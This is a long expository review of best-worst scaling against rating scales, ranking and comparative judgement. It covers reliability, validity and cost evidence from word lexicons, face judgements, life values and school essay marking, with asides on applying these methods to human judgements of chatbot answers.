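The maxdiff model is hard to believe as a description of how people choose. Few people reading four chatbot answers compare all 12 possible best-worst pairs, and with six answers there would be 30. The sequential model, in which people pick the best answer first and then the worst of the rest, seems more natural. The chance of picking an item as best is its b divided by the sum of all the b's. The chance of then picking one of the remaining items as worst is its 1/b divided by the sum of 1/b over those remaining items.

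Under the sequential model, the chance of picking A as best from the same four answers is 4/7.5, or 0.53. The values of 1/b for B, C and D are 0.5, 1 and 2, so the chance of then picking D as worst is 2/3.5, or 0.57. Multiplying the two gives 0.30, compared with 0.33 under the maxdiff model. Researchers often pay little attention to the difference because the results are so similar, and much of the software that offers a "MaxDiff" model fits the sequential one.

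We can tell the maxdiff and sequential models apart by multiplying the chance of one answer, such as A best and D worst, by the chance of its opposite, D best and A worst. Marley and colleagues prove that under the maxdiff model this product is the same for every pair in the tuple. Under the sequential model, the product for A and D is nearly twice the product for A and B. This test needs a lot of data because it depends on rare answers such as D best and A worst.

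Marley and colleagues also describe a version in which people choose more consistently from some tuples than from others. Each tuple has its own power, and every ratio in the table is raised to it. With a power of 2, the chance of picking A as best and D as worst rises from 0.33 to 0.59, although the items' values haven't changed. A power below 1 could represent a tuple of long, complicated answers that people find hard to compare.

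### Scoring thousands of items

Fitting a full model becomes slow when there are thousands of items, and a balanced design is usually impractical. *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs* (Hollis, 2018) introduces faster methods for this situation, which build up the scores one comparison at a time.

One approach borrows the Elo system for rating chess players. A best-worst answer about four items becomes five matches, one for each pair whose order the answer shows. All items start with the same rating, 1000 in the software described in *Calculating Aggregate Scores*, and the winner of each match takes points from the loser, with more points for a more surprising win. bwsTools' *elo*, a function for the statistical language R, limits the gain from one match to 30 points by default. Under the usual chess formula, an item then gains 15 points for beating an equal, about 23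 for beating an item rated 200 points higher, and about 7 for beating one rated 200 points lower. Ratings therefore account for the strength of an item's opponents, though less exactly than a fitted model does. They also depend on the order of the matches, so the function can process the matches in many random orders.

Another method, value scoring, is based on the Rescorla-Wagner rule from the psychology of learning, which describes how an animal adjusts its expectations after each experience. Every item has a value between 0 and 1. A best-worst answer about four items settles five pairs. In each pair, the winner's outcome is 1 and the loser's is 0, and each item's value moves part of the way towards its outcome, so one answer produces ten updates. An item with a value of 0.9 moves up less after a win than one with a value of 0.6, because its win was more expected.

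In Hollis's simulations and experiments, the new methods consistently beat those that earlier researchers had used for very long lists. Which new method worked best depended on how noisy the answers were, how the true values were distributed and how the researcher had built the tuples. But when Hollis and Westbury applied five scoring methods to their own data, they found only tiny differences and judged that any of the five would have worked almost as well. Value scoring did best for three properties of words, such as pleasantness, and the closed-form score did best for how concrete a word is.

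They had about 70 appearances or more for every word, so a more complex method could add little. The choice of method could matter more with eight appearances per item. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad also cite evidence that simple counts give results similar to those of more sophisticated statistical models, and Louviere and colleagues found that their counts for the six destinations had an almost linear relationship with the estimates from regression models. The simple count is therefore a sensible place to start for most projects. The main reason to use something else is a design in which some items were compared with much stronger items than others were.

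### How many items to show at once

Larger tuples settle more pairs per question but a smaller share of the pairs they contain. The table also shows the number of pairs settled per item read.

| Items in the tuple (n) | Pairs settled | Pairs in total | Share settled | Pairs settled per item read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 83% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 70% | 1.40 |
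| 6 | 9 | 15 | 60% | 1.50 |
| 8 | 13 | 28 | 46% | 1.63 |

The last column shows how quickly the benefit of larger tuples shrinks. Going from three items to four adds a quarter of a pair per item read, but going from six to eight adds only about an eighth, and no tuple reaches two pairs per item. The extra pairs also have limited variety, because every one includes either the best item or the worst. In a tuple of eight, the answer gives no information about the relative order of the six unpicked items.

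Louviere and colleagues prefer small tuples for this reason, and because people find them easier. If a larger tuple is unavoidable, they suggest asking further questions about the same items. After a person picks the best and worst of eight items, the researcher can ask for the best and worst of the remaining six, and then of the remaining four. These three rounds give a full ranking except for the order of the two middle items. However, the person has to make more decisions, and the researcher can no longer rely on the simplest counts to score the answers.

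Hollis returned to the question in *The role of number of items per trial in best–worst scaling experiments* (2019). According to Sulpizio and colleagues, whose team included Hollis, that work found that six items per question worked best for data quality and efficient collection. They used six in their study of taboo words, where each word appeared in 30 different sets and a session of about 45 questions lasted up to 15 minutes. Their items were words and short phrases, which are quick to read. Six long chatbot answers take far more reading, so the best number for them may well be smaller.

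## Do best-worst scores repeat better than ratings?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad describe their experiment as the first direct test of best-worst scaling against a rating scale. They used both methods to score 3,207 English terms for how positive or negative they sound. About half the terms were single words. The rest were short phrases with a negator such as "never", a modal verb such as "might" or an adverb of degree such as "very".

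Twenty online workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). For best-worst scaling, ten workers answered each of the 2N tuples of four terms, where N is the number of terms. Each method therefore used 20N answers, or about 64,000.

Split-half reliability, the correlation between the rankings from two random halves of the answers, averaged 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings over 100 random splits. Both figures are very high, so the difference in the number of answers needed matters more in practice. Ratings needed 10N answers in each half to reach 0.95, where N is the number of terms, while best-worst scaling reached that figure with 3N.

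The lead was larger when there were fewer answers. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of judgements. If a set of judgements has reliability R, a set k times as large has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Cutting the ratings per term from ten to three makes k equal to 0.3. The formula then gives 0.85, well below the 0.95 that best-worst scaling reached with the same number of answers.

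Best-worst scaling also seemed to work better with difficult phrases. The table gives the split-half reliability for different kinds of term, and its last column gives the correlation between the two methods' final scores.

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Ratings | Between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
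| Phrases with a degree adverb | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| – positive ones | 272 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| – negative ones | 95 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| – positive ones | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| – negative ones | 326 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Ratings of positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong" and "not hurt", hardly repeated at all. Some drop in correlation is expected, because correlations fall when items are close together, and these 83 mildly positive phrases differ much less from one another than the terms on the full list do. But the correlation fell much further for ratings than for best-worst scores on the same phrases. If best-worst scaling is better for complicated items, it would help people judging chatbot answers, which are more complicated than any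 of these phrases. However, the way the researchers split their data favours best-worst scaling, particularly for the difficult phrases.

### Both halves used the same tuples

Kiritchenko and Mohammad's conference poster shows that the two halves of the best-worst data contained different answers to the same tuples, so a term grouped with very positive terms scored too low in both halves. Ratings don't have this problem, because annotators rate each term separately.

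The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much this matters. Each time a term appears in a best-worst question, it gets 1, 0 or −1, and over the whole list these results have a variance of 0.5. The variance has three sources: real differences between terms (T), luck in which terms appear together (L), and disagreement between workers (D). A term's score in one half is an average over eight tuples with five answers each, which divides the luck by 8 and the disagreement by 40. Because both halves share the luck, it counts as agreement:

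reported reliability = (T + L/8) / (T + L/8 + D/40) = 0.98

The correlation between this half and an equally large set of answers to new tuples would be lower:

T / (T + L/8 + D/40)

The size of L depends on how often people disagree. For a long list of terms, it should be between about a third of T, if people disagree constantly, and 0.84 of T, if they never do. Solving the equations with these two values gives a correlation between 0.89 and 0.94 for new tuples, slightly lower than the 0.95 for ratings. This range is approximate, partly because the calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary ones.

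The effect is much stronger for the difficult phrases. If all the phrases in a group were equally positive, T would be zero within the group and the two halves of the ratings would be uncorrelated. The two halves of the best-worst data would still correlate at roughly 0.66 to 0.82, entirely because of luck that both halves share. The best-worst correlation for positive phrases with a negator is 0.79, so it may reflect few real differences or none.

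The last column of the table adds to this suspicion. If both methods were measuring the same differences between these 83 phrases, with the reliabilities in the table, their final scores should correlate at about 0.5, but the actual correlation is −0.05. The group includes only phrases that both methods scored as positive, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but probably not by that much.

If the same 64,000 answers were spread over tuples that were all different, the luck would average out along with the disagreement, and the same equations give a reliability of 0.96 or 0.97. Best-worst scaling would still be slightly ahead. Kiritchenko and Mohammad have published all their data, so anyone could check these estimates by putting different tuples in the two halves.

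### How much work is one answer?

The experiment collected the same number of answers with both methods, but a best-worst answer involves two decisions about four terms, while a rating is one decision about one term. The table shows what each method needed to reach a reliability of 0.95.

| Per term, in each half | Ratings | Best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 3 |
| Decisions | 10 | 6 |
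| Terms read | 10 | 12 |

Best-worst scaling needs 70 percent fewer answers and 40 percent fewer decisions than rating, but 20 percent more reading. For a project that pays by the hour, it is cheaper if a best-worst question takes less than 3.3 times as long as a rating. If the tuples are all different, so that luck no longer counts as agreement, that limit falls to between 1.2 and 1.8, because reaching 0.96 or 0.97 would take 1.2 to 1.8 times as many ratings as best-worst questions.

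Kiritchenko and Mohammad give no answering times, so their experiment doesn't show which method is more reliable for the same money. Answering times in other studies vary a lot. Hollis and Westbury's workers needed about three seconds to answer a question that compared four words. In *Literally Concrete or Figuratively Abstract?* (2026), Knupleš, Frassinelli and colleagues asked people which phrases, such as "throw ball" and "carry implication", were the most concrete and the most abstract. A survey of about 100 questions and eight attention checks took around half an hour, or about 17 seconds per question. People earned €5.35 per survey, so the ten answers collected for each phrase cost a little over 50 cents.

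Knupleš and colleagues also collected ratings of 1,823 of their English phrases on a five-point scale, and concluded that best-worst scaling was more reliable. Best-worst scores for the full English list had a split-half reliability of 0.89. The researchers collected similar numbers of answers per phrase, ten for best-worst scaling and nine for ratings, but people read each phrase about 40 times for the best-worst scores and only nine times for the ratings. The researchers also recruited the two groups from different websites and screened them differently, so some of the difference in reliability may come from the people rather than the method. In addition, the two halves used to calculate the best-worst reliability shared tuples. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.64, and the average ratings were bunched nearer the middle of the scale.

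A simpler question may not save much time when most of the work is reading the items. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight people as they rated image captions directly and as they compared them. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading, and comparing wasn't significantly faster. With so few participants, this is weak evidence about time. People agreed with each other more when comparing, and said that comparing felt more natural and less ambiguous.

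A best-worst question about four long chatbot answers could take nearly four times as long as rating one of them, which would be over the limit on either estimate. But if one person has to read all four answers anyway, the reading takes equally long with both methods, and the person makes two picks instead of giving four ratings.

### The same person on another day

Split-half reliability measures the consistency of scores combined across many people. To see how consistent individuals are, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 of the terms twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed 37 percent of the time, by an average of 1.27 points when it did, so most changes were probably of a single point. Changes were more common after longer gaps. People changed their ratings of single words more often than those of phrases, but for 12 of the 90 phrases the average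 change was at least two points. The researchers didn't repeat any best-worst questions in this way, so their experiment doesn't show whether people's picks are more stable than their ratings.

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* compares the two methods on photographs of faces. In one experiment, 332 people judged how distinctive 30 faces looked. Half rated each face from 1 to 9, and the other half saw five faces at a time and picked the most and the least distinctive. Everyone repeated the task, on average five or six days later. The correlation between a person's first and second scores averaged 0.66 with best-worst scaling and 0.53 with ratings. In another experiment, 202 people judged how trustworthy 31 other faces looked, and the correlations averaged 0.76 with best-worst scaling and 0.63 with ratings. In the distinctiveness experiment, the best-worst group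 saw the same faces grouped into new sets the second time, so repeated sets can't explain the higher correlation.

However, the best-worst group had more chances to judge each face. Each face appeared in five of their questions in the first experiment and six in the second, while the rating group rated it only once. To judge distinctiveness, the best-worst group made 60 picks from 150 face appearances, while the rating group gave 30 ratings, one per face. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ratings would have matched best-worst scaling if people had rated each face 1.7 times in the first experiment or 1.9 times in the second, so two ratings per face should have been enough. The formula may overestimate how much a second rating helps, because someone who rates a face twice in a few minutes may remember the first number and repeat it, including any mistake.

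Best-worst scaling was clearly more reliable per question. If a question about five faces takes twice as long as a rating, though, best-worst scaling has almost no advantage per minute. Sessions took about seven minutes, but the paper doesn't give separate times for the two methods.

It also shrinks when researchers average over people. Cronbach's alpha here predicts how well one group's average scores would agree with those of another group of the same size. With eight people judging distinctiveness, alpha was 0.70 for best-worst scaling and 0.66 for ratings. With 50 people, it was 0.95 and 0.93. The results for trustworthiness were similar. Ratings from ten or eleven people would be about as reliable as best-worst answers from eight. One would expect a small gain, since everyone judged every face and each person's leniency therefore cancelled out.

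The same paper also tested whether the scores predicted later rankings. 389 people judged the attractiveness of 30 faces with both methods, then ranked six sets of three of those faces. In every set, people's best-worst scores predicted their rankings better than their ratings did. On a standard measure of how well a model fits the data, the differences between the methods ranged from 67 to 155, where anything above 10 is substantial. But the researchers point out that ranking three faces is very similar to picking the best and worst of five, which was one reason they ran the repeat experiments. The single rating was again at a disadvantage, because equal ratings don't predict which of two faces will rank higher.

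Children might benefit most from a method without numbers. In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) asked 73 children aged five and six to help an alien called Zeb learn which of 30 faces looked trustworthy. Some children rated the faces on a five-point scale illustrated with cups of increasing size, and the others picked the most and least trustworthy of five faces. The children repeated the task the next day. Those who made best-worst picks were significantly more consistent than those who gave ratings, and the same was true of 72 adults who did the same tasks.

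These results have the same imbalance, with five best-worst appearances per face against one rating. Another problem is that all the participants in the best-worst group saw the same sets of faces in the same order in both sessions, so any chance effects of the grouping were repeated, and some people may have remembered their picks.

When scores were averaged over everyone, best-worst scaling had a higher alpha than ratings for the children (0.88 against 0.81), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the adults, ratings had the higher alpha (0.98 against 0.95). Burton and colleagues call the adult difference significant, but the p-value they print, "< .25", wouldn't normally count as significant and may be a misprint. Even if that difference isn't real, the adult result gives no reason to expect best-worst scaling to produce better group averages when everyone judges every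 item.

### Why the middle of a ranking is unstable

Ranking a whole list also avoids asking people for numbers. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) compared ranking with best-worst scaling in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, so their results are not direct evidence about ratings. They asked people how important ten life values were to them, including benevolence, security and power. People's values usually change over years, so a change in someone's answers within a few minutes is probably measurement error.

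One group of 101 people dragged the ten values into order twice. Another group of 100 people twice answered 11 best-worst questions, each about five or six values. The researchers measured agreement between the two attempts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.69 for best-worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking. If there are no ties, 0.47 means that about 74 percent of pairs of values stayed in the same order.

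The best-worst version took 8.6 minutes on average, against 4.6 for ranking, so people could have ranked the values almost twice in the same time. Averaging two rankings probably wouldn't have closed the gap. If the values and errors are normally distributed, it would raise agreement from 0.47 to about 0.6.

The rankings were least stable in the middle. The value in sixth place changed 81 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for first place and 62 percent for last. One reason is that a value in first place can only move down, while one in sixth place can move up or down.

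The middle values are also closer together. In a further experiment, 148 people did both tasks. When the wording stayed the same, the average best-worst scores of the values people ranked first and second differed by 0.40, and those of the values ranked ninth and tenth by 0.38. The other neighbouring ranks differed by only 0.11 on average. If the error in comparing two values has a standard deviation of 0.4, people would reverse two values that are 0.40 apart about 16 percent of the time, and two that are 0.11 apart about 39 percent of the time.

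A ranking forces people to order these middle values even if they have no preference, whereas best-worst scaling lets them avoid picking a value as best or worst. On average, people left 2.3 of the ten values unpicked, so those values tied at zero. The study used a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, so pairs that people find hard to order often drop out of the comparison. That makes sense if they are indifferent, but it also means that some of the higher agreement for best-worst scaling came from leaving difficult pairs undecided.

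Memory may also have helped. The best-worst group answered the same 11 questions both times, with the values in each listed in the same order. Some participants in both groups saw different wording on the second attempt, for example "helpful, honest, forgiving" instead of "benevolence". When the wording stayed the same, agreement was 0.82 for best-worst scaling and 0.55 for ranking. When it changed, agreement fell to 0.41 and 0.31, which cut best-worst scaling's lead from 0.27 to 0.10. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to people interpreting the two versions differently, which is plausible, but new wording also makes it harder to repeat an answer from memory.

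### Lexicons with thousands of words

Researchers have also used both methods to build large emotion lexicons, which are lists of words scored for the feelings they convey. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) used best-worst scaling to score 20,007 English words on the three properties in its title. Valence is how positive a word is, arousal is how active or excited it is, and dominance is how powerful or in control it is. The scores make up the National Research Council Canada (NRC) VAD lexicon.

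Mohammad extended the lexicon in 2025, using a rating scale instead of best-worst scaling. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a seven-point scale with a label on each point, from "very negative feelings" to "very positive feelings". *Breaking Bad* (Mohammad, 2025) counts 35,162 new terms, which include recent words such as "deepfake" and, for the first time, thousands of common phrases.

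The table compares both versions with an earlier lexicon that Warriner and colleagues made with ratings in 2013. The last three columns give split-half reliability.

| Lexicon | Method | Terms | Answers per term | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and colleagues (2013) | Ratings | 13,915 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| NRC VAD, first version (2018) | Best-worst scaling | 20,007 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
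| NRC VAD, new terms (2025) | Ratings | 35,162 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In the first two rows, best-worst scores were much more reliable than ratings, especially for arousal and dominance, even among the words that the two lexicons share. But the question format may not explain the whole difference. The lexicons used different workers and instructions, the best-worst halves shared tuples, and workers saw each word at least 48 times in the best-worst questions, compared with about 20 ratings in the older lexicon. The third row shows how much these other conditions can matter, because the new ratings were more reliable than the best-worst scores on all three properties with only eight answers per term.

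The third row isn't a fair test either, because the terms are different. Its reliability figures are also surprisingly high. Eight ratings give four in each half, so by the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.99 for valence would mean that two individual raters typically correlate at about 0.96. In the 2017 experiment, a worker's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.9 with the mean ratings of all the other workers, which should be easier to match than one other person's ratings. Clearer labels and stricter checks probably helped. Mohammad inserted questions with known answers, corrected workers immediately when they got some of these wrong, and discarded all the answers from anyone who scored below 80 percent. Workers could also look up unfamiliar words, and if many of them used the same dictionary or chatbot, their answers would agree more without necessarily being better.

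A good rating scale doesn't guarantee such figures. *WorryWords* (2024) asked over a thousand people to rate 44,450 words from −3 (very calm) to 3 (very anxious), and reported a split-half reliability of 0.82. The property being judged, the choice of words and the checks on workers seem to matter at least as much as the choice between ratings and best-worst questions. Mohammad's lecture slides (2026) still present best-worst scaling as more reliable and less biased than rating scales.

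The latest NRC VAD lexicon, version 2.1, contains scores from both methods. The summary on its project page, Mohammad's *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (2018), still describes only the best-worst method, although most of the roughly 55,000 terms now have scores from ratings. The difference matters when comparing an old word with a new one, because zero on the new rating scale means people associate a word with neither positive nor negative feelings, whereas a middling best-worst score only means the word fell near the middle of the 2018 list.

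## Is a more repeatable score also a truer one?

Scores can be reliable without being valid, as when every reader favours long answers, and a short calculation shows how far the two qualities can drift apart. Suppose real helpfulness varies between answers with a variance of T. All readers also share a liking for length, unrelated to helpfulness, which adds a variance of B. Each reader's own random disagreement has a variance of D. For the average score of k readers,

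reliability = (T + B) / (T + B + D/k)

correlation with real helpfulness = √(T / (T + B + D/k))

The shared bias raises the first figure, because it is the same in every group of readers, and lowers the second. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | T | B | D | Readers | Reliability | Correlation with real helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each answer alone | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
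| The same, with more readers | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Comparing answers side by side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

In the last row, seeing the answers together makes their lengths more obvious. Readers disagree less, so the scores become more reliable, but they measure helpfulness less well. If comparing reduced the disagreement without increasing the bias, both figures would rise. We can't tell from reliability alone which has happened. A score needs some reliability to be valid, because its correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the limit is 0.71.

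Testing validity therefore requires a standard independent of the judgements. The ranking task in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* doesn't quite qualify, because someone misled by a hairstyle when picking faces will probably be misled again when ranking them.

### Predicting how fast people recognise words

Hollis and Westbury tested the scores against an outside measure, reaction times in a lexical decision task, where a person sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a word. If a word's meaning affects how quickly people recognise it, more accurate scores for meaning should predict these times better.

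The researchers collected best-worst scores for 1,040 words on four properties: valence, arousal, concreteness and age of acquisition, which is how old people think they were when they learned a word. Psychology students judged valence and age of acquisition in a laboratory, and online workers judged the other two. Each property took at least 18,200 questions. The researchers then compared their scores with older ones from other teams, who had asked for a numeric estimate of age of acquisition and used rating scales for the other three properties.

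| Property | Older method | Best-worst scores and reaction times | Older scores and reaction times | Best-worst and older scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | Numeric estimate | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Arousal | Nine-point scale | 0.164 | 0.036 | 0.77 |
| Concreteness | Five-point scale | −0.227 | −0.206 | 0.93 |
| Valence | Nine-point scale | −0.265 | −0.266 | 0.96 |

All the figures are correlations, and the negative ones mean that people recognised concrete and pleasant words faster. Best-worst scores predicted reaction times significantly better for age of acquisition and arousal. For age of acquisition, they explained 44 percent of the variation in reaction times, compared with 35 percent for the numeric estimates. For arousal, they explained less than 3 percent, so the gap is small in absolute terms, though it looks large.

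Hollis and Westbury repeated the test with controls for length, frequency and several other features that affect how fast people recognise a word. Best-worst scores for age of acquisition still added information to the numeric estimates, but not the other way round. The same happened with two other sets of reaction times. Best-worst scores for arousal lost their advantage under these controls.

For concreteness, the two methods differed only in a more suitable test. When people had to decide whether a word was concrete or abstract, best-worst scores explained 2.9 percent of the variation in response times beyond what the ratings explained, while the ratings explained nothing beyond the best-worst scores. This is probably the cleanest result in favour of best-worst scaling, because the task depends directly on the property people had judged.

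Hollis and Westbury also checked how the predictions improved with more data, using random samples with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers per word. For three of the properties, best-worst scaling did better than ratings at every sample size. For valence, it did better with up to four answers per word, the two methods were level at eight, and ratings did better at 16. Some of the early lead may come from extra reading, because one best-worst answer per word means that people read each word four times. The researchers suggest that 8 to 16 best-worst answers per word are enough, compared with the 20 to 25 answers that rating studies usually collect, though this means people read each word 32 to 64 times.

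### Was the question format responsible?

The better predictions might have come from the way Hollis and Westbury scored the answers. To check, they turned the old ratings into artificial best-worst data. They put the words in groups of four, drew one of its old ratings at random for each word, and ordered the four words by those ratings. Then they applied the five scoring methods they had used on the real picks. None of the methods predicted reaction times significantly better than plain averages. For age of acquisition, the correlations were about 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 for averages.

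This result suggests that the cause is the question format rather than the scoring formula. It is weaker evidence about what happens when one person compares four words, because the ratings in each artificial group could come from four different people. A strict rater's number for "love" might have been compared with a lenient rater's number for "soup", so the rescoring did not remove the differences between raters.

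Nobody randomly assigned people to a method, either. The older scores came from other teams, with other participants and instructions. The gap was largest for age of acquisition, where the best-worst judgements came from students in a laboratory and the older ratings came from a much broader group of online workers. Students may be more like the people who take part in reaction time experiments. Hollis and Westbury think this is unlikely to explain their results, because their students' valence scores predicted reaction times no better than online ratings did, while their online workers' arousal scores predicted them better. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a difference specific to age of acquisition. Hollis and Westbury also chose the scoring method for each property by how well it predicted the reaction times, which gave best-worst scaling a very small advantage.

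A harder problem is that the two methods' correlations with reaction times seem to approach different limits. As answers accumulate, random error averages out, and each correlation levels off at a height that depends on what the scores measure. If ratings and best-worst choices differed only in noise, both curves would level off at the same height, though one would need more answers to get there. For age of acquisition, arousal and concreteness, the best-worst curve seems to end higher. Hollis and Westbury conclude that the methods measure partly different things, although they admit that they had too few numeric estimates to say exactly where that curve would end.

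Age of acquisition provides the study's most direct test of whether the scores are true, because other researchers have recorded when children actually learn words. The largest such list comes from multiple-choice tests of schoolchildren. Best-worst scores correlated with it at 0.673, and numeric estimates at 0.668. Three smaller lists, based on parents' reports, picture naming and school vocabulary, also showed no significant difference between the two methods.

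Random error in a set of scores should weaken all their correlations by the same proportion. The numeric estimates' correlation with reaction times was 11 percent lower than that of the best-worst scores, but their correlation with the children's tests was less than 1 percent lower. Extra noise in the estimates can't easily explain both differences. It seems more likely that best-worst scores for age of acquisition also reflect something else that affects how fast people recognise a word. Word length may be part of this, since the best-worst scores correlated more strongly with it (0.50 against 0.44), but it can't be all of it, because the best-worst scores still predicted reaction times better after the researchers controlled for length.

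For arousal, more ratings per word didn't improve the predictions at all. Hollis and Westbury suggest that arousal has several aspects, such as the excitement of a kiss and the alarm of a gun, and that people rating one word at a time switch between them. Seeing four words together might push people towards an aspect that all four share. But the researchers also suggest that arousal may have no effect on how fast people recognise words. In that case, the ratings measured arousal correctly, and the best-worst scores predicted the times only because familiarity or some other feature had influenced people's picks. The best-worst scores' advantage disappeared after the controls, which fits this second explanation. A biased score can do better on an outside test if the bias is related to whatever the test measures.

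### Tests with a known answer

A task with a correct answer avoids some of these difficulties. In *Do Discrete Choice Experiments and Rating Scales Elicit the Same Preference Judgments?*, Gronau, Bennett and colleagues (2023) had people judge how saturated colours were, which the researchers could set exactly. Each person did the task both by choosing between options and by rating them. The researchers then compared a model in which a person's choices and ratings drew on a single internal impression of each colour with one in which they drew on separate impressions. The data supported the single impression and suggested that choices might be a more sensitive measure of it than ratings.

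In the earlier formula, rating = f(v + e), this means that v is the same in both tasks and only the step from impression to answer differs. That seems to conflict with Hollis and Westbury's conclusion, but saturation is a single, simple property, while arousal and helpfulness have several aspects, and the other items on the screen can change which aspect a person thinks about. Having the same people judge the same items is a much stronger design than Hollis and Westbury's, so repeating the study with words or chatbot answers would be valuable.

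There is some evidence that scores and direct comparisons differ more on subjective tasks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analysed six crowdsourcing experiments in which some people compared items directly and others gave scores, which the researchers converted into comparisons. The statistical evidence that the two methods gave different results was stronger for the more subjective tasks, such as judging advertising taglines or search results. However, the experiments had between 388 and 1,000 responses each, and a larger sample can produce stronger evidence even when the difference is no larger.

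Less noisy choices don't always give better estimates. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found that paired comparisons were usually quicker than scores, and that each contained less noise but also less information. Comparisons gave smaller errors only in tasks where their noise was low enough to make up for the lost information. *Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023) found that more people favoured the objectively better option when choosing than when rating, mostly because choices were more sensitive to differences in value. The size of this effect depended on how many steps the rating scale had and whether people saw the options together or separately. People who rate items side by side on a fine scale may therefore get some of the benefit of comparing.

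*Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026) found little benefit from comparing videos instead of rating them. In the experiment, 36 people watched 58 videos of falling objects, some of which behaved in ways their material shouldn't allow. People rated how expected each outcome was, and also chose the more expected outcome from pairs of videos. Both methods separated the normal videos from the strange ones, and comparing did so only slightly more clearly. The two sets of scores were about equally reliable and correlated strongly with each other.

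### Essays and other exam results

School essays are closer to chatbot answers than single words or colours are. Exam researchers call paired comparison of essays comparative judgement. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 essays of around 500 words from a national English exam that pupils in England take at 16. Seventeen markers had each given every essay a mark out of 40, and a separate group of 16 examiners had compared the essays in random pairs. The study checked how well the resulting scores matched two outside measures, the same pupils' coursework marks and their English Literature results.

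| Source of the scores | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, standardised by marker | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, standardised by marker | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Comparisons of random pairs | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
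| Comparisons of adaptively chosen pairs | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Comparing random pairs gave better scores than a single mark. But each essay was compared about 13 times, and two standardised marks did at least as well in less time. The marking times are rough because they are based on the markers' own estimates. Each correlation covers only 121 to 128 pupils, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

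Benton and Gallacher reconstructed each real comparison from one marker's marks for the same two essays, counting the essay with the higher mark as the winner and settling ties at random. These reconstructed comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as the real ones did. If anything, the real ones should have had an advantage, because the examiners who made them had marked this exam before and the markers hadn't. Unlike the artificial tuples of words, each reconstructed comparison used two marks from the same person, so that person's leniency cancelled out. Benton and Gallacher conclude that placing two essays next to each other doesn't improve people's judgement of them. The gains come from collecting many judgements and from removing differences between markers.

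Comparing essays didn't favour long ones any more than marking did, though very short essays got low scores from both methods. The judges were trained examiners, and length may impress untrained readers more. *Marking reliability studies 2017* (2017) also compared marking with ranking and paired comparison, and didn't find one method clearly better than the others either.

### When the reliability figure itself is too high

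The last row of the table comes from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software chooses each new pair using the results so far. It tends to pair essays that seem similar in quality, because an examiner learns little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one. This should save work, and users of the method reported very high reliability.

They usually measured it with a statistic called scale separation reliability, which compares the spread of the scores with their estimated error:

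reliability = 1 − (error / spread)²

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial with 357 pupils' design portfolios. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 units and an average error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.95.

The reliability statistic will be too high if choosing pairs adaptively exaggerates the spread of scores. Suppose 16 essays are equally good and examiners decide every comparison by tossing a coin. If winners are always paired with other winners, as in the early rounds of a chess tournament, one essay will win its first four comparisons, the last of them against an essay that had also won every time. A scoring model counts that as a win over a very strong opponent and moves the lucky essay far up the scale. With random pairs, its opponents would have had ordinary records, and later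 comparisons with lower-scoring essays would have given it more chances to lose. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which completely random data produced reliabilities above 0.8.

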